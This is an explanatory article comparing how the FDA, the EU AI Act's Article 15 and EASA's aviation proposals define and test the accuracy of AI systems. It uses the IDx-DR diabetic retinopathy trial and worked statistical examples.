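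Another 73 patients completed the procedures without a usable result. The readers could not supply a grade for 40 of them. Assuming that the program was wrong about all 40 lowers sensitivity to 80.7%, with an interval that starts at 76.7%, which would still rule out 75%. The program rejected the other 33 patients' images as too poor, and 10 of those patients had the disease. Counting those 10 as misses would give a sensitivity of 83.2% (173 of 208). This is harsh because, under the product's warnings, clinicians should retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

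The program missed about 13% of cases in ordinary clinics, whereas an almost identical program had missed 3% on a laboratory dataset (a sensitivity of 97%). Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop in sensitivity to better reference photographs, inexperienced camera operators and a less selected group of patients.

The trial's share of correct alarms may not hold for other groups of patients, because it depends on how common the disease is among those tested. Of the 238 patients the program flagged, 173 (72.7%) had the disease. But to get enough cases, the researchers had recruited 319 of the 819 patients by seeking out people with high blood sugar. Among the other 500, 19% had the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 67% of alarms would be correct in that group, and about 48% in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease.

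The FDA's decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, sets no minimum accuracy for later retinal diagnostic software. It requires makers to report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals, test under the expected conditions of use, and measure how much results vary between users and cameras. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for only one camera model. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the maker ran at eight sites in 2023 for a version using a cheaper handheld camera that covers less of the retina.

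### Current FDA guidance

The FDA's fullest advice on testing is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft from January of that year. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a top priority for the next twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will be a recommendation, and companies may propose other methods that satisfy the law.

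The draft says that test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the development data. One site is generally not enough to show that the data represent the intended patients, and at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Companies that test on foreign patients should explain how those patients and their medical care compare with those in the US.

Companies should also report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site, equipment and type of disease. They need enough patients to prove a claim about a group only if they intend to make that claim. This keeps trials affordable, but the group results can be very uncertain. In the IDx-DR trial, 19 patients had swelling at the centre of the retina that showed up on a separate scan. The program flagged 16 of them, or 84.2%, with a confidence interval from 60.4% to 96.6%. The overall sensitivity was similar,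 but 19 patients are too few to tell whether the program misses 5% or 35% of such cases.

The FDA wants companies to fix the success criteria, sample size and analysis before the study. It generally does not accept a main analysis that compares a percentage with the goal without allowing for sampling error. By that standard, the IDx-DR trial passed because it ruled out 75%, and comparing 87.2% with 85% would not have been enough.

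The draft also warns about programs that reject poor images. Suppose two phone apps use the same model to detect a skin disease, but one rejects more images. That app may look more accurate only because it has discarded the difficult cases. FDA recommends reporting how many cases the program rejects and recalculating the results with every rejected case counted as an error, much as in the calculation of the 83.2% above.

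FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on planned changes. In the plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. If FDA accepts the plan as part of its review, the company can make those changes without a new submission for each. The plan doesn't cover changes the company didn't foresee. A company could, for example, plan to retrain its program on newer images and release the retrained version only if it passes a specified test.

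Monitoring requirements after sale are less strict than one might expect, given how much the sepsis model's results varied between hospitals. FDA says manufacturers should watch for changes in patients, inputs and performance, but it generally does not require a monitoring plan in applications for devices that reach the market because they are equivalent to an existing one. It may require one for a new type of device or a device that needs full approval.

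None of this settles how to handle devices built on generative AI, for which there may be no single correct output. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on evaluating these devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

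### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include programs that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or mark exams. A doorbell that only detects whether someone is there would probably not count. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout its life. The provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use.

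The Act does not specify an accuracy metric or figure. Article 9 requires providers to choose metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, providers also check their own compliance, although authorities can inspect the documentation and challenge the result.

Other articles partly define the population for which accuracy should be measured. Article 10 requires test data to be sufficiently representative of the people and setting for which the system is intended. Article 13 requires the instructions to mention known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups.

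Article 15 does not require a confidence interval. Suppose two providers each declare that their hiring program agrees with expert recruiters 92% of the time. The first program agreed on 46 of 50 test applications, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 98%. The second agreed on 4,600 of 5,000, which narrows the range to between 91% and 93%. Both providers could print the same figure in the instructions, and an employer would have to ask for the test report to see the difference.

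Technical standards should make "appropriate" more definite. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the Commission's request, and one draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025, and in October 2025 they adopted faster procedures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A general standard that covers both exam marking and credit scoring can hardly set one minimum accuracy for both, so it will probably give more guidance on how to choose and measure accuracy than on how much is enough.

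The missing standards were a main reason for postponing the rules. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law is August 2028. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) also says that the Act will take full effect in 2028. As of December 2026, Article 15 is law, but providers do not yet have to comply with it.

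### European aviation proposals

The AI Act largely leaves aircraft to aviation law, though it requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when making aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its method in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In November 2025 it turned that work into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, and planned a second one to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. The concept paper and NPA 2025-07 are not binding, and both deal with models that stop learning before approval.

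Under the concept paper, an applicant first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the program is meant to work. For a camera that helps pilots find the runway, the domain might specify ranges of distance, approach angle, visibility and sunlight, and exclude snow. For most of these ranges, engineers can check whether a flight is inside them, much as they could check a precondition.

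EASA then asks whether the data are complete and representative. Complete data cover the whole domain, while representative data contain its conditions in about the same proportions as real flights. A dataset can easily be one without the other. Data from ordinary flights may contain almost no landings into low sun, and a dataset with equal numbers of images from every condition would give the wrong average accuracy for real flights.

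Covering every combination soon requires a large number of images. If engineers divide each of the four ranges into five bands, there are 625 combinations. To show with 95% confidence, for each combination separately, that the error rate is below 5%, they need at least 59 images per combination with no errors, or 36,875 in total. A 5% error rate would still be far too high for most airborne uses.

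The acceptable failure rate comes from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. For large aeroplanes, EASA's guidance says a failure that could destroy the aircraft must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. For a "major" failure, which might greatly increase the crew's workload, the limit is once in 100,000 hours. If the runway camera analyses one image per second, that is once in 360 million images. By the 3/ε rule, showing this would take more than a billion images without an error. So the applicant has to show instead that the rest of the system, including other sensors and the pilot, would catch most of the mistakes.

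The concept paper also asks applicants for a numerical bound on how much worse the model could do on new data from its domain than on the data they tested. A held-out test gives a tighter bound than learning theory. With 100,000 independent images, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 0.39 percentage points above the measured one. That margin is good for most software but far larger than one in 360 million. The bound also assumes that the test images resemble real flights, which is why EASA examines the data first.

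EASA is the only one of the three that gives formal methods a definite role. Aviation standards already let engineers replace some tests of conventional software with proofs. In 2023 EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a study of a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. They considered properties including stability under small changes in the sensor readings and monotonicity, meaning that the estimate never rises as signs of damage increase. Like other partial specifications, these properties rule out some absurd estimates but do not establish accuracy.

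### How the three differ

| | FDA | EU AI Act | EASA proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the number | The maker, in discussion with FDA | The provider | The applicant, from aircraft safety limits |
| Population | The intended patients | The people and setting in the stated purpose | The conditions in the operational design domain |
| Mathematical proof | Not requested | Not requested | A bound on new data; formal methods for some properties |
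| Change in the program or its use | New submission if significant, unless an accepted plan covers it | New assessment after a substantial modification | EASA approval for major design changes |

The last row covers deliberate changes. Data can also shift without any decision by the company, and the shift may go unnoticed. EASA's approach handles this best when the change takes the aircraft outside its defined domain, because the system can monitor the conditions and warn the crew. A clinic's patients can slowly become older or sicker without crossing such a boundary, so FDA and the AI Act have to rely on monitoring after sale.

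### Criticisms and answers

*Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two major device trade associations found the FDA draft at least partly redundant with existing guidance. Other commenters wanted it to cover only advanced kinds of AI, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*, which counts 48 submissions. FDA partly addresses both points in the draft, explaining that it repeats some earlier recommendations to help manufacturers apply them to AI, and that many of them may be especially relevant to machine learning. A full answer will have to wait for the final version. Repeated advice seems a minor problem compared with the badly misleading result a company can get by testing at a single hospital.

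Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and makes excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only bought time. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the changes help companies to comply while keeping the law's main provisions. On accuracy, though, Article 15 could equally be criticised for requiring too little, because a provider can satisfy its wording with a low figure as long as it can defend that figure as appropriate. The extra time will help if the standards set out how to defend the figure; otherwise, providers will have the same problem in December 2027.

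The hardest objection to using neural networks in aviation is that aircraft need failure rates below the error rates that anyone can demonstrate for these networks. In its concept paper, EASA expects to limit the use of machine learning, for now, where software needs the two highest levels of assurance, which apply when a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. This restriction keeps programs that are hard to prove reliable out of the most dangerous roles, but it also delays any safety benefit they might bring there. EASA has also overseen research on representative data, generalisation and robustness through an EU-funded project called MLEAP.
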